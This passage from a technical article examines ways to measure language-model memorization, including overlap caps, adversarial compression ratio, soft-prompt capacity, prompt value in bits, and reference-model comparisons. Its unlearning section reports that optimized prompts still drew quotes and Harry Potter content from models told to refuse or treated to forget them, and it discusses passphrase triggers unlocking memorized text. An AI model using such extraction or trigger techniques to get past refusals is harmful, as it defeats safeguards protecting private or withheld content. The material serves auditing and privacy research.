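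The scheme doesn't fit the stock phrase or the guessed email address well. It would count a stock phrase long enough to fill the test window as recited, along with a software license, even though the license can't be deduced from the prompt. It would count an email address that appears on a single web page as recollected, since the address has no duplicates and follows neither pattern. For privacy, Prashanth and colleagues recommend concentrating on recollection, because a model might reveal personal details after seeing them only a few times. But that category will include addresses the model guessed unless somebody also checks the prompt for clues.

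### Prompts that have learned the answers

A person can usually spot a name or a pattern in a prompt, but a prompt produced by an optimization program may contain clues that no reader would recognize. Researchers ran into this problem while testing how many facts BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, had learned. With handwritten prompts such as "Dante was born in ___", BERT got 31.1% of the facts right.

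Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the wording around the subject with adjustable vectors. A vector is a list of numbers, and a model normally converts each token into one before processing it. For each relation, such as place of birth, they tuned the vectors on several hundred examples until BERT gave the right answers, without changing BERT's weights. They then tested BERT with the tuned vectors on other facts. Accuracy rose to 48.6%, so the better prompts seemed to retrieve facts already stored in BERT's weights.

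The control repeated the procedure on a network with the same design but random weights. This network stored no facts, so its correct answers could only have come from tuning the prompts. With tuned prompts, it got 19.9% right, compared with 50.8% for the trained BERT on the same questions.

The tuning examples included none of the test facts, but the two sets shared regularities. In the data for continents, 72% of the answers were Antarctica, so a prompt that always elicits "Antarctica" will be right most of the time. Subject names also helped. A simple statistical classifier trained on the same examples learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. Prompts in ordinary words can also favor particular answers. Adding "a" to the end of the prompt "has the position of" raised the share of BERT's answers that were "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%.

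Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not isolate stored knowledge. BERT may store the fact that somebody's native language is French while the prompt also favors French, and the subtraction would credit that fact to the prompt alone. Zhong and colleagues add that a random network is harder to tune, so the control may understate what a prompt can learn. They therefore marked a fact as easy if any of three models could predict it from the tuning examples alone. The models were the simple classifier and two partly or wholly randomized versions of BERT. Tuned prompts raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the rest. The smaller gain is better evidence that tuning also helped retrieve stored facts, although some of the hard facts may follow patterns that all three models failed to capture.

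In their 2023 survey of such tests, *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues still considered it unclear whether optimized prompts improve results by leaking new knowledge into the model. Such prompts can certainly hold new knowledge. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes packing 7,168 tokens of text into 16 trained vectors, from which Llama 3.2 1B could reproduce it. Sixteen vectors would ordinarily represent 16 tokens. With prompts like these, even a long verbatim output is not evidence that the weights hold the text. The overlap score can't detect the problem because the vectors contain no characters to compare.

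A random network is a poor control for the guessed email address or the stock phrase. Given a handwritten prompt, it would produce gibberish in both cases, which shows that the trained weights contributed something. But they could have contributed knowledge of the naming convention or of ordinary English rather than memory of a particular text.

### Comparing instead of discarding

A text can be easy to guess from the prompt and also be in the weights. Luo and colleagues present low overlap as a necessary condition for a valid test of memorization, so a hit with high overlap doesn't show whether the weights contain the text. An auditor who reports only low-overlap hits can therefore miss real leaks.

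The cap can even exclude targets that are hard to guess, because the score measures only how much of the target the prompt contains. Suppose Maria's address is sunbird7@tolvera.com. The prompt contains the domain but nothing useful about "sunbird7", and the overlap is 8/15, or 0.53. A cap of 0.5 would discard this address, although a correct answer would be excellent evidence of memorization. Similarly, if the prompt contains the first ten digits of a twelve-digit phone number, the overlap is 0.83, but there are still a hundred possibilities for the last two digits.

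The comparison with unseen texts that Cooper and colleagues build into their definition of extraction needs no cap. The unseen texts serve as controls, and the tester scores each text by how readily the model produces it. With N controls, the test computes

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the target) ÷ (N + 1).

A small p means the model produces the target more readily than it produces almost any comparable text it has not seen. The tester sets a threshold for p in advance, which limits how often the test wrongly classifies an unseen text as memorized.

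For Maria Keller, the controls could be 999 people whose addresses are not in the training data, with prompts that give their names and employers. If her address is maria.keller@tolvera.com, hundreds of the controls may score as high as she does, and the test does not show that the model memorized her address. If it is sunbird7@tolvera.com and the model still produces it readily, perhaps no control scores as high, and p is 1/1000. Clues help the model with the controls as much as with the target, so researchers don't need to discard prompts that contain them.

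Luo and colleagues ran a version of this comparison, and it supports their conclusion better than the cap does. They collected 16,826 further examples and removed every address that also occurred in the training data. At each cap they tried, the model recovered nearly the same share of these unseen addresses as of the training addresses. If it had memorized many addresses, it should have recovered a larger share of those it had seen, including those with plenty of clues. The comparison uses averages, so it does not rule out that the model memorized a few addresses.

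The stock phrase is harder to match. Its controls should be equally common phrases that the model has never seen, but a phrase that common is almost certainly in the training data. A newly written apology would be a poor substitute because it would be less predictable, so the stock phrase would score higher and could be mistaken for memorized text. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only to the extent that the controls match the targets.

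## The shortest prompt that produces a text

Cowen's toothpick yields an article only if the directions for reading it are about as long as the article. If a much shorter prompt makes a model output the article, most of the text presumably came from the weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues turned this idea into a measure, the adversarial compression ratio (ACR):

ACR = number of tokens in the target ÷ number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

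The model has to output the target exactly under greedy decoding, but the prompt can be any string of tokens, including gibberish. In one example, the four-token prompt "urgesTOBE quote!" produces Hamlet's "To be or not to be, that is the question", which is 12 tokens long, so the ratio is at least 3. Schwarzschild and colleagues count a training text as memorized if its ratio exceeds 1. They also suggest a stricter threshold, the ratio by which an ordinary compression program shrinks the same text. With a program designed for short strings, far fewer texts pass.

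Nobody can try every prompt, so an optimizer starts with five random tokens and keeps swapping tokens to make the target text more likely. If the resulting prompt produces the target, the optimizer starts again with one token fewer. Otherwise, it starts again with five more. The shortest prompt it finds may not be the shortest that exists, so the true ratio may be higher than the reported one. For models with fewer than seven billion weights, the search takes between a few minutes and about ten hours per text on one graphics card.

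### Quotes, news and random strings

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the measure on Pythia 1.4B with several kinds of text. The Wikipedia figure below is approximate and comes from Dang and Mohaisen.

| Text | Share with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|
| Famous quotes | 47% |
| The same quotes, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 11% |
| Wikipedia sentences from the training data | about 5% |
| Associated Press sentences from November 2023, after the training | 0% |
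| 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens | 0% |

The order of the results is sensible, and a second optimizer, which makes random swaps, gave the same order. Larger Pythia models also compressed more of the quotes. But most ratios were modest. The quotes averaged 1.17, so a typical prompt was nearly as long as the quote it produced.

Schwarzschild and colleagues take the drop from 47% to 11% as a sign that the ratio detects exact wording. But they report that they never saw the model compress a text from outside its training data, and most of the paraphrases were presumably new to the model. Some paraphrases may have compressed because they kept long pieces of the original. Even so, a paraphrased quote resembles a famous quote much more than a news sentence does, so the false alarm rate among quotes could be closer to 11% than to zero.

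### Two attempts at unlearning

The ratio has been most useful in practice for checking unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows chosen knowledge. As a preliminary test, Schwarzschild and colleagues told Llama 2 7B Chat not to give famous quotes. The model refused ordinary requests, but short optimized prompts still produced the quotes, with an average ratio above 4 for the five they tried. The ratio correctly indicated that the model still held the quotes, since an instruction doesn't change the weights.

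They then trained Phi-1.5, a small open model, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. To make it unlearn 5% of them, they continued the training in reverse, lowering the probability of those answers. After 16 steps the model could not complete any of the answers exactly, but a considerable share still had a ratio above 1. By step 20 it was making up new answers. For example, it said that one author's parents were an environmental scientist and an architect, when the original answer was an estate agent and a doctor.

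The other test was of a method that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich published in 2023 for making Llama 2 forget Harry Potter. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the treated model still answered questions about the books in Russian, and that it still assigned lower surprisal to correct answers than to wrong ones. Prompts optimized only to force an affirmative reply drew 57% of the correct responses from the original model and 50% from the treated one. Nearly as much Harry Potter text had a ratio above 1 after the treatment as before it.

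These comparisons are more convincing than a single ratio because they use the same texts in the same model before and after the treatment. A short prompt can specify about as much in both cases, so a ratio that hardly changes suggests that the weights still hold most of what they held. How much is left is harder to judge. For the invented authors, we would need to run the same search on a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen them, since some of the answers might be compressible just because they are plain English.

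### How much a short prompt can specify

A prompt shorter than the text it produces doesn't by itself show that the text is stored in the weights. The ratio counts tokens, and a freely chosen prompt token can carry much more information than a token of ordinary prose.

Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000^k prompts of k tokens, so each prompt token can carry up to log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits. Prose needs far fewer bits per token. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for passages from old books that imply about 3.1 bits per token for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8 for Pythia 1.4B. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) reports losses equivalent to 3.8 to 4.3 bits per token for the smaller Pythia 410M. All are well above the 1.4 bits of fluent model-written prose, which is more predictable than what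 people write.

Four prompt tokens can therefore carry about 62 bits, about as much as 20 tokens of prose at 3 bits each. The probabilities of all 20-token texts add up to 1, so at most 2^60 of them can have a probability of 2^−60 or more. There are about 2^62 four-token prompts, enough in principle for each of those texts to have its own. So a ratio of 5 is possible for a text the model has never seen.

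This limit rises as models improve. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, or 17 bits per token, which puts the limit for Llama 3.1 8B at about 5.6. A fixed threshold of 1 is even further below what a prompt could achieve without memorization. Dang and Mohaisen similarly object that neither a threshold of 1 nor the ratio of a compression program accounts for how well a particular model predicts text.

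When a text takes more bits to encode than its prompt can carry, counting bits does prove that the weights store some of the text. The Gettysburg Address has about 365 tokens, so at 3 bits per token, encoding it with a model that had never seen it would take more than 1,000 bits. An eight-token request carries at most 125 bits, and the weights must supply the rest. The surprisal must be measured with a model that hasn't memorized the speech, because a model that has would assign each token a high probability.

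By the same arithmetic, the random strings were almost certain to pass. A random token takes 15.6 bits to specify, which is the most a prompt token can carry. There are 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as nine-token strings, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can be produced by a prompt shorter than itself, whatever the weights contain. The failure to compress a hundred random strings is therefore almost no evidence about how often the test gives false alarms.

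The news sentences are a real test because, at around 4 bits per token, prompts a quarter of their length could in principle have been enough. The optimizer found no prompt shorter than the sentence itself, so in practice optimized prompts used only a small part of their capacity. The case for a threshold of 1 depends on this finding, which comes from Pythia models and 2024 optimizers.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) gives some idea of why the capacity goes unused. The researchers measured how evenly prompts draw on the tokens they use, where 1 is perfectly even. Optimized prompts for Pythia scored 0.93 and natural ones 0.80, so an optimizer chooses from nearly the whole range. But when the researchers removed tokens one at a time, one token usually had an outsized effect and most of the others hardly mattered.

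### A quotation from after the training

Cooper and colleagues tested the threshold on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA finals, long after Llama 2 13B was trained. The optimizer found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05. It found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", a ratio of 1.21. With a threshold of 1, both count as memorized.

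The remark did not pass the original test, however, because Cooper and colleagues had relaxed the condition for success. In 11 of their 16 runs, the published software had marked the run as successful even though greedy decoding did not reproduce the target. The software checks each token with the correct earlier tokens already in place, and the optimizer stops as soon as every token is the most probable, even by a tiny margin. A small numerical difference during generation can then change one token, and the output diverges from there. Cooper and colleagues do not know whether this affected the results published in 2024.

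They instead required the target's tokens to have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9. For 23 tokens, this guarantees only about a 9% chance (0.9^23) of sampling the whole remark, and it doesn't guarantee that greedy decoding would produce it.

Brunson's prompt also contained many of his own words, including "worst", "possible scenario" and "go do". The prompt for Gretzky's line shared no words with it. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for every target token it reuses. A total penalty of more than one token would bring Brunson's ratio below 1 and leave Gretzky's unchanged. They have not tested this correction, and it would not penalize clues that share no words with the target.

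An auditor can't tell from one remark how often such false alarms occur, and would have to run the same search on many unseen quotations as controls. The controls would have to resemble the target closely, because optimizers find prompts more easily for short texts and for texts like those in the training data, according to earlier work that Melamed, McCabe and Huang cite. At up to ten hours per text, a few hundred controls could take thousands of hours.

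### Whole pages in one trained vector

A prompt can hold much more if the optimizer can adjust the model's input vectors directly instead of choosing tokens from the vocabulary. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* describes packing thousands of tokens into 16 trained vectors and also measures how much a single vector can hold. The texts were old books, fan fiction posted after October 2024, and random English words. In the table, length is the longest text for which the model got 99% of the tokens right, and bits are how much the vector lowered the text's surprisal on average.

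| Model | Text | Length in tokens | Bits supplied by the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Old books | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | New fan fiction | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random words | 792 | 4,541 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Old books | 512 | 2,120 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | New fan fiction | 512 | 2,214 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Random words | 316 | 2,265 |

Each model's vector can hold a roughly fixed number of bits, which hardly varies with the kind of text, and a text fits if its surprisal is below that number. The length of text that fits does vary. The old books were probably in the training data, but they fitted no better than fan fiction that the models had never seen. If one vector counted as one token, the new fan fiction would have a compression ratio of 1,568. A ratio of lengths is therefore meaningless for trained vectors, and an auditor has to count bits.

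*Progressive Cramming* found a weakness in the 99% criterion like the one in the ACR software. The few wrong tokens tended to come right at the start, and greedy decoding then diverged from the text. For texts of 1,568 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B got 99.96% of the tokens right when given the correct earlier tokens, but only 40% on average when it generated the text itself. Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at every step. A single vector still held 1,438 tokens on average.

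The measured capacity of Pythia 1.4B was 430 tokens, compared with 160 in the earlier study, so this measure depends heavily on the optimization. The ACR probably does too. A better optimizer would find shorter prompts for both unseen and memorized texts, so an auditor who used one would need to repeat the news control.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) also proves a theoretical limit. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a given number of prompt vectors can take only finitely many distinguishable values. The maximum length at which a model can produce every text therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of vectors. Beyond that length, the share of texts that any prompt can produce falls exponentially. In experiments with one to five vectors, the length at which half the attempts failed grew almost exactly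 in proportion to the number of vectors. The tightest estimates of the limit were about 5 to 11 times the measured growth per vector, so real prompts fall well short of it here too.

### Several prompts instead of one short one

The criterion that Dang and Mohaisen propose counts different prompts instead of measuring the shortest. They reason that a model should produce a memorized text after many unrelated prompts. The number required is

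prompts required = memorization score × number of tokens in the target, rounded up.

The score depends on how confidently and accurately the model continues the text when given only the text's opening, and short openings count more. The optimizer is allowed at least ten attempts, each from a different random start, but stops once it has found enough prompts. The prompts must differ in meaning, as measured by a separate language model. For 900 web passages averaging 66 tokens, the formula required an average of 2.6 prompts per passage.

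Among the famous quotes, 90% of attempts succeeded for those that Pythia 6.9B had memorized by this criterion, and 10% succeeded for the others. For the smallest model, the figures were 60% and 1.8%. This comparison is largely circular, because a text needs enough successful attempts to count as memorized.

The controls are better evidence. The optimizer found no prompt for any of 1,000 random strings. Pythia 6.9B had memorized 84% of the original quotes but only 3 of 95 altered versions, in which Dang and Mohaisen had changed at most two words. For 94 of the 95 altered quotes, the search found a prompt that produced the original instead. The optimizer was searching for prompts that would produce the altered words, so the original words almost certainly came from the weights.

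The format of the prompt also affected the results under this criterion. Llama 2 7B Chat had memorized 89.5% of the quotes when the prompt had no chat markers and 20% when it had them. Adding the markers lowered the share for Qwen3 14B only from 82.1% to 68.4%. Dang and Mohaisen recommend that auditors test chat models without the markers.

Finding several prompts that produce a text shows that the text is easy to elicit, but not that the prompts contributed little. The definition doesn't limit their length, and a 20-token prompt can carry 312 bits, several times the number needed to specify a short quote. Dang and Mohaisen argue that the prompts worked like keys in a lookup table, since most had little similarity in meaning to the quotes they produced. But a prompt that looks meaningless to people can convey a lot to a model. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023)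 replaced ordinary requests, such as one to describe how stars form, with optimized gibberish that led to similar answers. Many of these prompts also worked on models they had not been optimized for. The altered quotes are stronger evidence that the model stored the originals than the fact that the prompts look strange.

### The count, the copied text and the passphrase

If each number and each comma takes one token, an eight-token request to count from 1 to 1000 produces about 2,000 tokens, a ratio of 250. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) makes the same point with a request to repeat the word "cat" 1,000 times. Nordby found that four trained vectors were enough to make even a Pythia model with 70 million weights repeat a single token with almost no error. The ratio for such outputs can be arbitrarily high, since a longer count or repetition needs hardly any more prompt.

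Counting bits avoids this mistake. Once the pattern is clear, the model can predict each further number almost with certainty, so the whole list may take only a few dozen bits to encode. The request can contain more bits than that, so the output is not evidence that the weights store a particular list.

The ratio gives the right result for the copied text. A prompt that contains the whole passage and a request to repeat it is longer than the passage, so the ratio is below 1 unless some shorter prompt also works. The multi-prompt criterion is less reliable here, because it may require only one prompt for a short text with a low memorization score. An optimizer that starts from random tokens is unlikely to find a prompt that contains the passage, but the definition allows one.

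The ratio is very informative to anyone who knows the passphrase. Its twelve letters and digits make at most 12 tokens, so a secret text of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of at least 83. This supports the conclusion from the earlier comparison in bits, that the text is in the weights.

An auditor who doesn't know the passphrase would have to find it among about 5 × 10^18 possibilities. The optimizer improves a prompt in small steps, but a passphrase with one wrong character may bring the secret text no closer than a random string does. The search would then probably fail and report no compression. The multi-prompt criterion would not help, because it would very likely require more than one prompt for a text this long, and only one exists.

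## How many bits of an output the prompt supplies

The length of a prompt is a poor guide to how much it contributes. One word can lead a model straight to a text, and a thousand irrelevant words may bring it no nearer. Pass therefore measures a prompt by how much more probable it makes the target:

prompt value = log₂ [P(target | prompt) ÷ P(target)]

P(target) is the probability that the same model outputs the target without the prompt. Equivalently, the prompt value is the surprisal without the prompt minus the surprisal with it. A value of 10 bits means that the prompt makes the target 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. The value is negative if the prompt makes the target less likely. For example, a request for a limerick in French would make the Gettysburg Address less likely.

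Anyone who can see the token probabilities can calculate the prompt value by running the target through the model twice, once after the prompt and once without it. The calculation needs no training data and no search for prompts.

In a chat service, some text, such as the operator's instructions, always comes before the user's message. Pass treats this fixed background as part of the model, so "without the prompt" means with the background alone. An auditor has to decide where the background ends, and the decision can greatly change the result. Suppose a search tool has fetched an article and the user asks the model to repeat it. The prompt value may be hundreds of bits if the article counts as part of the prompt, but only a few bits if it counts as background.

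### The model as the reference machine

Pass derives the prompt value from algorithmic information theory, and the derivation shows why the weights never appear in it. In that theory, the complexity of a text z, written K(z), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print z. K(z | p) is the length of the shortest such program when the computer can also read another text, p. The algorithmic mutual information between them is the number of bits that p saves:

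I(p : z) = K(z) − K(z | p)

If p is a copy of z, the program only has to print p, so having p shortens the program by nearly K(z) bits.

No procedure can calculate K for every text, so Pass replaces the general-purpose computer with the language model. Once the weights and the prompt are fixed, the output depends only on the random choices made in sampling, so a "program" for the model is a string of bits that determines those choices.

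All possible outputs can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a stretch as long as its probability. A random number between 0 and 1 then selects an output. For example, an output with a probability of 1/8 might occupy the stretch from 0.25 to 0.375. Every number in that stretch begins 0.010 in binary, so the three bits 010 are enough to select the output, and its surprisal is also three bits. Most stretches don't line up with the binary digits this neatly, but Pass proves that the shortest program is always less than two bits longer than the surprisal. The mutual information therefore differs from the prompt value by less than two bits.

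A program doesn't need to contain anything that the machine already has. A program that makes an ordinary computer print the Gettysburg Address has to include the wording in some form, but a prompt for a model that has memorized the speech needs only enough bits to select it. This accounting attributes the bits of an output to either the prompt or the random choices, and doesn't count whatever the weights contain.

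### The human-contribution ratio

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turn the same quantity into a share by dividing it by the output's surprisal:

human-contribution ratio = (surprisal without the prompt − surprisal with it) ÷ surprisal without the prompt

The ratio is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if it makes the output certain. The name reflects the researchers' interest in cases where a person gives a model a draft or an idea and the model writes the text.

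A draft that the model only has to polish should get a higher ratio than a title alone, because the draft determines more of the wording. The ratio counts everything in the prompt as the person's contribution, including any text pasted in from another model.

The ratio also depends on the sampling temperature, even when the person's input and the weights stay the same. Raising the temperature makes the model pick improbable tokens more often. At a very high temperature, the model picks tokens almost at random whatever the prompt, and the ratio falls toward zero.

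### The six test cases

The table below shows both measures for the test cases, with illustrative figures. For the stock phrase, the prompt is the first half of the sentence and the target is the second.

| Test case | Surprisal without the prompt | Surprisal with the prompt | Prompt value | Human-contribution ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copied text | 300 bits | 2 bits | 298 bits | 99% |
| The count | 30 bits | 2 bits | 28 bits | 93% |
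| The stock phrase | 23 bits | 1 bit | 22 bits | 96% |
| The famous speech | 40 bits | 5 bits | 35 bits | 88% |
| The guessed email address | 50 bits | 3 bits | 47 bits | 94% |
| The passphrase | 300 bits | 5 bits | 295 bits | 98% |

The result is almost the same for the copied text and the passphrase. Pass acknowledges that a single trigger token can raise the probability of a long output by hundreds of bits, and compares this to a short key that decrypts a long message.

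When the reference machine is a language model, a prompt can provide much more information about a text than the prompt itself contains, which isn't possible with an ordinary computer that has no limit on running time. A further check is therefore to compare the prompt value with the number of bits the prompt could hold. The passphrase holds at most 62 bits, so most of its 295 bits of value must come from the weights. In the copied case, the prompt contains the whole passage, which easily accounts for its 298 bits of value.

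This check can fail when a model calculates its output instead of remembering it. A request for the first 90 decimals of the square root of 7, for example, could have a value of about 300 bits, far more than such a short sentence holds, but a capable model might calculate the digits. The check also misses the famous speech, because its prompt value is only 35 bits, which a request of eight tokens could hold.

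Without a prompt, the speech has a surprisal of only 40 bits because the model has memorized it. For a model that had never seen it, the surprisal would be more than 1,000 bits. Most of the 40 bits come from the opening words, which distinguish the speech from everything else the model might write. Each later word is nearly certain. The title removes 35 of the 40 bits, so by this measure, a user who typed only the title supplied 88% of the speech.

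The other 12%, or 5 bits, measures what the prompt left to chance, such as whether the model would begin with a heading or which manuscript copy it would follow. It is not the share that came from the weights. If further training made the model recite the speech perfectly whenever it saw the title, the surprisal with the prompt would fall from 5 bits to zero and the human-contribution ratio would rise to 100%, even though the weights would store the speech more reliably than before.

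By contrast, if a request for a new poem about autumn lowers the poem's surprisal from 400 bits to 370, the ratio is 7.5%. The other 370 bits are again chance, but it is reasonable to credit them to the model, because the person did not choose the words and the weights determined which words were likely. The ratio suits new writing like this, which Xie and colleagues designed it for. It fails for recited text because generating a memorized passage involves little chance.

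The email address would get a similar score whether the model guessed it or remembered it, because either way the address is improbable without Maria Keller's name and likely with it.

### Two opposite readings of one ratio

The prior-aware test uses nearly the same ratio, but Tiwari and colleagues take a high value as evidence of memorization. A value of 295 bits would therefore indicate a large contribution from the prompt under one method and an association stored in the weights under the other. The denominators differ slightly because the prior-aware test uses random prefixes, while Pass leaves the prompt out. This difference can change the value, but it doesn't explain the opposite interpretations.

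The ratio measures only how strongly the prompt and the target go together. By Bayes' rule,

P(target | prompt) ÷ P(target) = P(prompt | target) ÷ P(prompt),

so in a consistent set of probabilities, the target is as good a sign of the prompt as the prompt is of the target. Linguists have long used the logarithm of this ratio, called pointwise mutual information, to find pairs of words that occur together unusually often. Two texts can go together because training linked them, as with the passphrase, or because one contains the other, as with the copied text.

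Tiwari and colleagues can read a high ratio as memorization because they apply the test only to pairs of consecutive passages from the training data, where the first passage usually doesn't contain the second. In one experiment, they trained more than 350 small models on data that included invented sentences such as "Quantum doughnuts might not exist, but theoretical bakers remain hopeful." A reader couldn't work out from the first half of that sentence that theoretical bakers come next, so the models must have learned the connection in training. The researchers varied the mix from 60 exact copies of a sentence to 180 garbled versions, each sharing only a fifth of its tokens with the original. The ratio correlated strongly with counterfactual memorization.

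Xie and colleagues consider input that a person gives a model as material for a text. If that input is new, a high ratio must be due to its content. Each reading of a high ratio is sound for its intended kind of material, but an auditor usually doesn't know which kind they have.

Testing a reference model that was never trained on the target could show which reading is correct. The passphrase would be useless to that model, while the copied passage would help it as much as it would help any other model.

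### Models that reason before they answer

The calculation so far assumes that the model begins the target immediately. A model that reasons first might reach the same answer with or without a hint, but take much longer without it. Comparing only the probabilities of the final answer would then miss the time the hint saved. The human-contribution ratio has this problem because it doesn't count time spent thinking.

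Pass's solution is to add a charge for thinking. Suppose a model has written t tokens of reasoning and has to answer at that point. The cost is

surprisal of the target + log₂(cost of thinking for t tokens).

The cost of a run is the lowest value this reaches at any point in the reasoning. Pass does many runs with the prompt and many without it, and takes the median cost of each set. The prompt value is the median without the prompt minus the median with it.

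Because of the logarithm, doubling the amount of thinking adds one bit, the same as halving the probability of the target. For example, suppose thinking is measured in tokens of reasoning, and a model without a hint needs 1,000 tokens before it gives the right answer a probability of one half. The total is about 10 + 1 = 11 bits. With the hint, the model needs only 125 tokens and the total is about 7 + 1 = 8 bits, so the hint is worth 3 bits.

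If each attempt to produce the answer uses c tokens and succeeds with probability q, the expected number of tokens used until one succeeds is c ÷ q. The logarithm of this number is the cost defined above. A prompt value of 3 bits therefore means that reproducing the answer without the prompt typically takes 2^3 = 8 times as many tokens.

The median keeps rare lucky runs from deciding the result. Other percentiles, such as the 20th, can give different results.

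### Twelve school problems

Pass tried this on twelve problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems with worked solutions. In one, somebody counts 300 birds at a lake on the first day. The number doubles on the second day and drops by 200 on the third, and the question asks for the total over the three days. The prompt being valued was the first step of the worked solution, here that the number doubled to 600, and the target was the final number, 1,300.

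The model was a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights. Pass ran it on each problem 64 times with the first step and 64 times without, and calculated the probability of the right answer at every point in the reasoning. Writing a token counted as using 32 times as many resources as reading one.

For six of the twelve problems, the first step had a positive value at all three levels Pass marked in the distribution (20%, 50% and 80%). With time to think, the model reached a good answer sooner when it had the first step. In five of these six problems, however, the first step made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer immediately, so a comparison without thinking would have given these hints a negative value. Perhaps a model that has just read "600 birds" tends to answer 600 when it must give a number immediately.

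For the other six problems, the first step hurt, made little difference or had mixed effects. Sometimes it helped the faster runs and hurt the slower ones, or the reverse. A correct hint therefore doesn't always help, at least for this model.

Pass also recalculated the hints' values assuming that the reasoning already existed and the model only had to read it, which takes much less time than generating it. Several hints then lost nearly all their value, which suggests that they had mainly saved time. Others kept a substantial advantage, apparently because they had led the model to reasoning that made the right answer more likely.

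In a preliminary comparison, giving the first step as a hint had much less effect in the user's message than at the start of the model's own reasoning, so Pass put it in the reasoning. The model may have treated the hint as a claim to check when it appeared in the user's message. The experiment was meant to show that counting the thinking can reverse a result, and twelve problems and one small model are enough for that. They are not enough to show how often this happens.

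### Bits as time saved

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, use the same difference in surprisal to measure how much a prompt speeds up a search. They consider tasks whose solutions can be checked reliably, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests. Given unlimited time, an agent could try every possible program until one passed, so information is useful because it shortens the search.

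The search time for a particular line of reasoning that solves the task is defined as its length divided by its probability. Dividing by the probability prevents lucky guesses from appearing to shorten the search. Suppose an agent has to find a secret string of n bits. It could guess the first k bits and try every possibility for the rest. A successful run would take only 2^(n−k) steps, but the guess is right with probability 2^(−k). Dividing the steps by this probability gives a search time of 2^n, however many bits the agent guesses.

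Search time halves for each bit that the prompt removes from the surprisal of the successful reasoning. A hint that names the right technique might supply ten such bits, making the search about 1,000 times as fast. A complete plan removes the need to search, so the agent only has to carry it out.

Achille and Soatto apply the formula to a specified line of reasoning, while Pass applies it to the final answer and treats the reasoning as a source of randomness. If many lines of reasoning lead to an acceptable answer, Achille and Soatto divide each possible time limit per attempt by the probability of success within that limit, and take the lowest result. Pass decided against this approach because very rare successes can determine the result, and estimating that result may take an exponential number of runs.

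Achille and Soatto's formula covers training as well as prompting. They see no fundamental theoretical difference between giving a model useful data in a prompt, through a search tool or through training. Comparing outputs with and without one of these sources measures what that source contributes. Pass and Xie and colleagues leave out the prompt and keep the weights the same, so their results measure the prompt's contribution. Measuring what training on the speech contributed would require comparing the model with one trained without the speech.

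### What counts as the output

The prompt value always refers to one exact target, and Pass shows that the choice of target can decide the result. Suppose a model proves a conjecture by Paul Erdős without any help. Somebody then adds a long random string to the proof and declares the whole text to be the output. A prompt that supplies the random string will have a value of hundreds of bits. That value is correct for the declared output, even though the prompt contributed nothing to the proof.

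One remedy is to put the output into a standard form before measuring, as Pass did by using only the final number in the school problems. If the output is a proof that a program can check, the target can be any proof the program accepts. The prompt value then depends only on how much thinking the model typically needs, with and without the prompt, to produce one. For outputs that no program can check, Pass suggests the untested idea of having a model reword the text, in the hope that meaningless filler will disappear.

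The same choice affects the email address, since the target could be the address alone or the whole reply that contains it. If the rest of the reply adds 10 bits of surprisal both with and without the prompt, the prompt value is still 47 bits. But the total rises from 50 bits to 60, so the human-contribution ratio falls from 94% to 78%.

For the Gettysburg Address, an auditor could add up the probabilities of the five manuscript copies, so that small differences in wording don't affect the result. Paraphrasing the speech would be a mistake if the question is where Lincoln's exact wording came from.

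## How many bits the weights supply, measured against a reference model

The prompt value is found by changing the prompt while keeping the same model. To measure the weights' contribution, we instead keep the prompt and compare the model with a reference model, which has similar general ability but was not trained on the target. If the tested model gives the target a much lower surprisal than the reference model does, its weights probably hold something that the reference model's weights lack.

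The tested model's surprisal isn't enough by itself, because models predict some texts well whether or not they trained on them, as *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes. The correction that takes the least computation uses a file compressor as the standard. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a score that divides a text's surprisal by its size after compression with the program zlib. But zlib saves space mainly by shortening repeated strings of characters, without using any knowledge of English. Half of a stock phrase with no repetition therefore compresses about as badly as an odd sentence of the same length. A second language model is a better standard because it also predicts the stock phrase well.

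### Unintended memorization and generalization

John Morris and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition in *How much do language models memorize?* They divide the information a model holds about its training data into generalization, which is what the model has learned about the process that produced the data, such as the regularities of English, and unintended memorization, which is what it holds about the particular dataset beyond that.

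The definition uses K, the shortest-program length behind the prompt value, which is known as Kolmogorov complexity. For a text x, a reference model R and a tested model M,

unintended memorization = K(x | R) − K(x | R, M).

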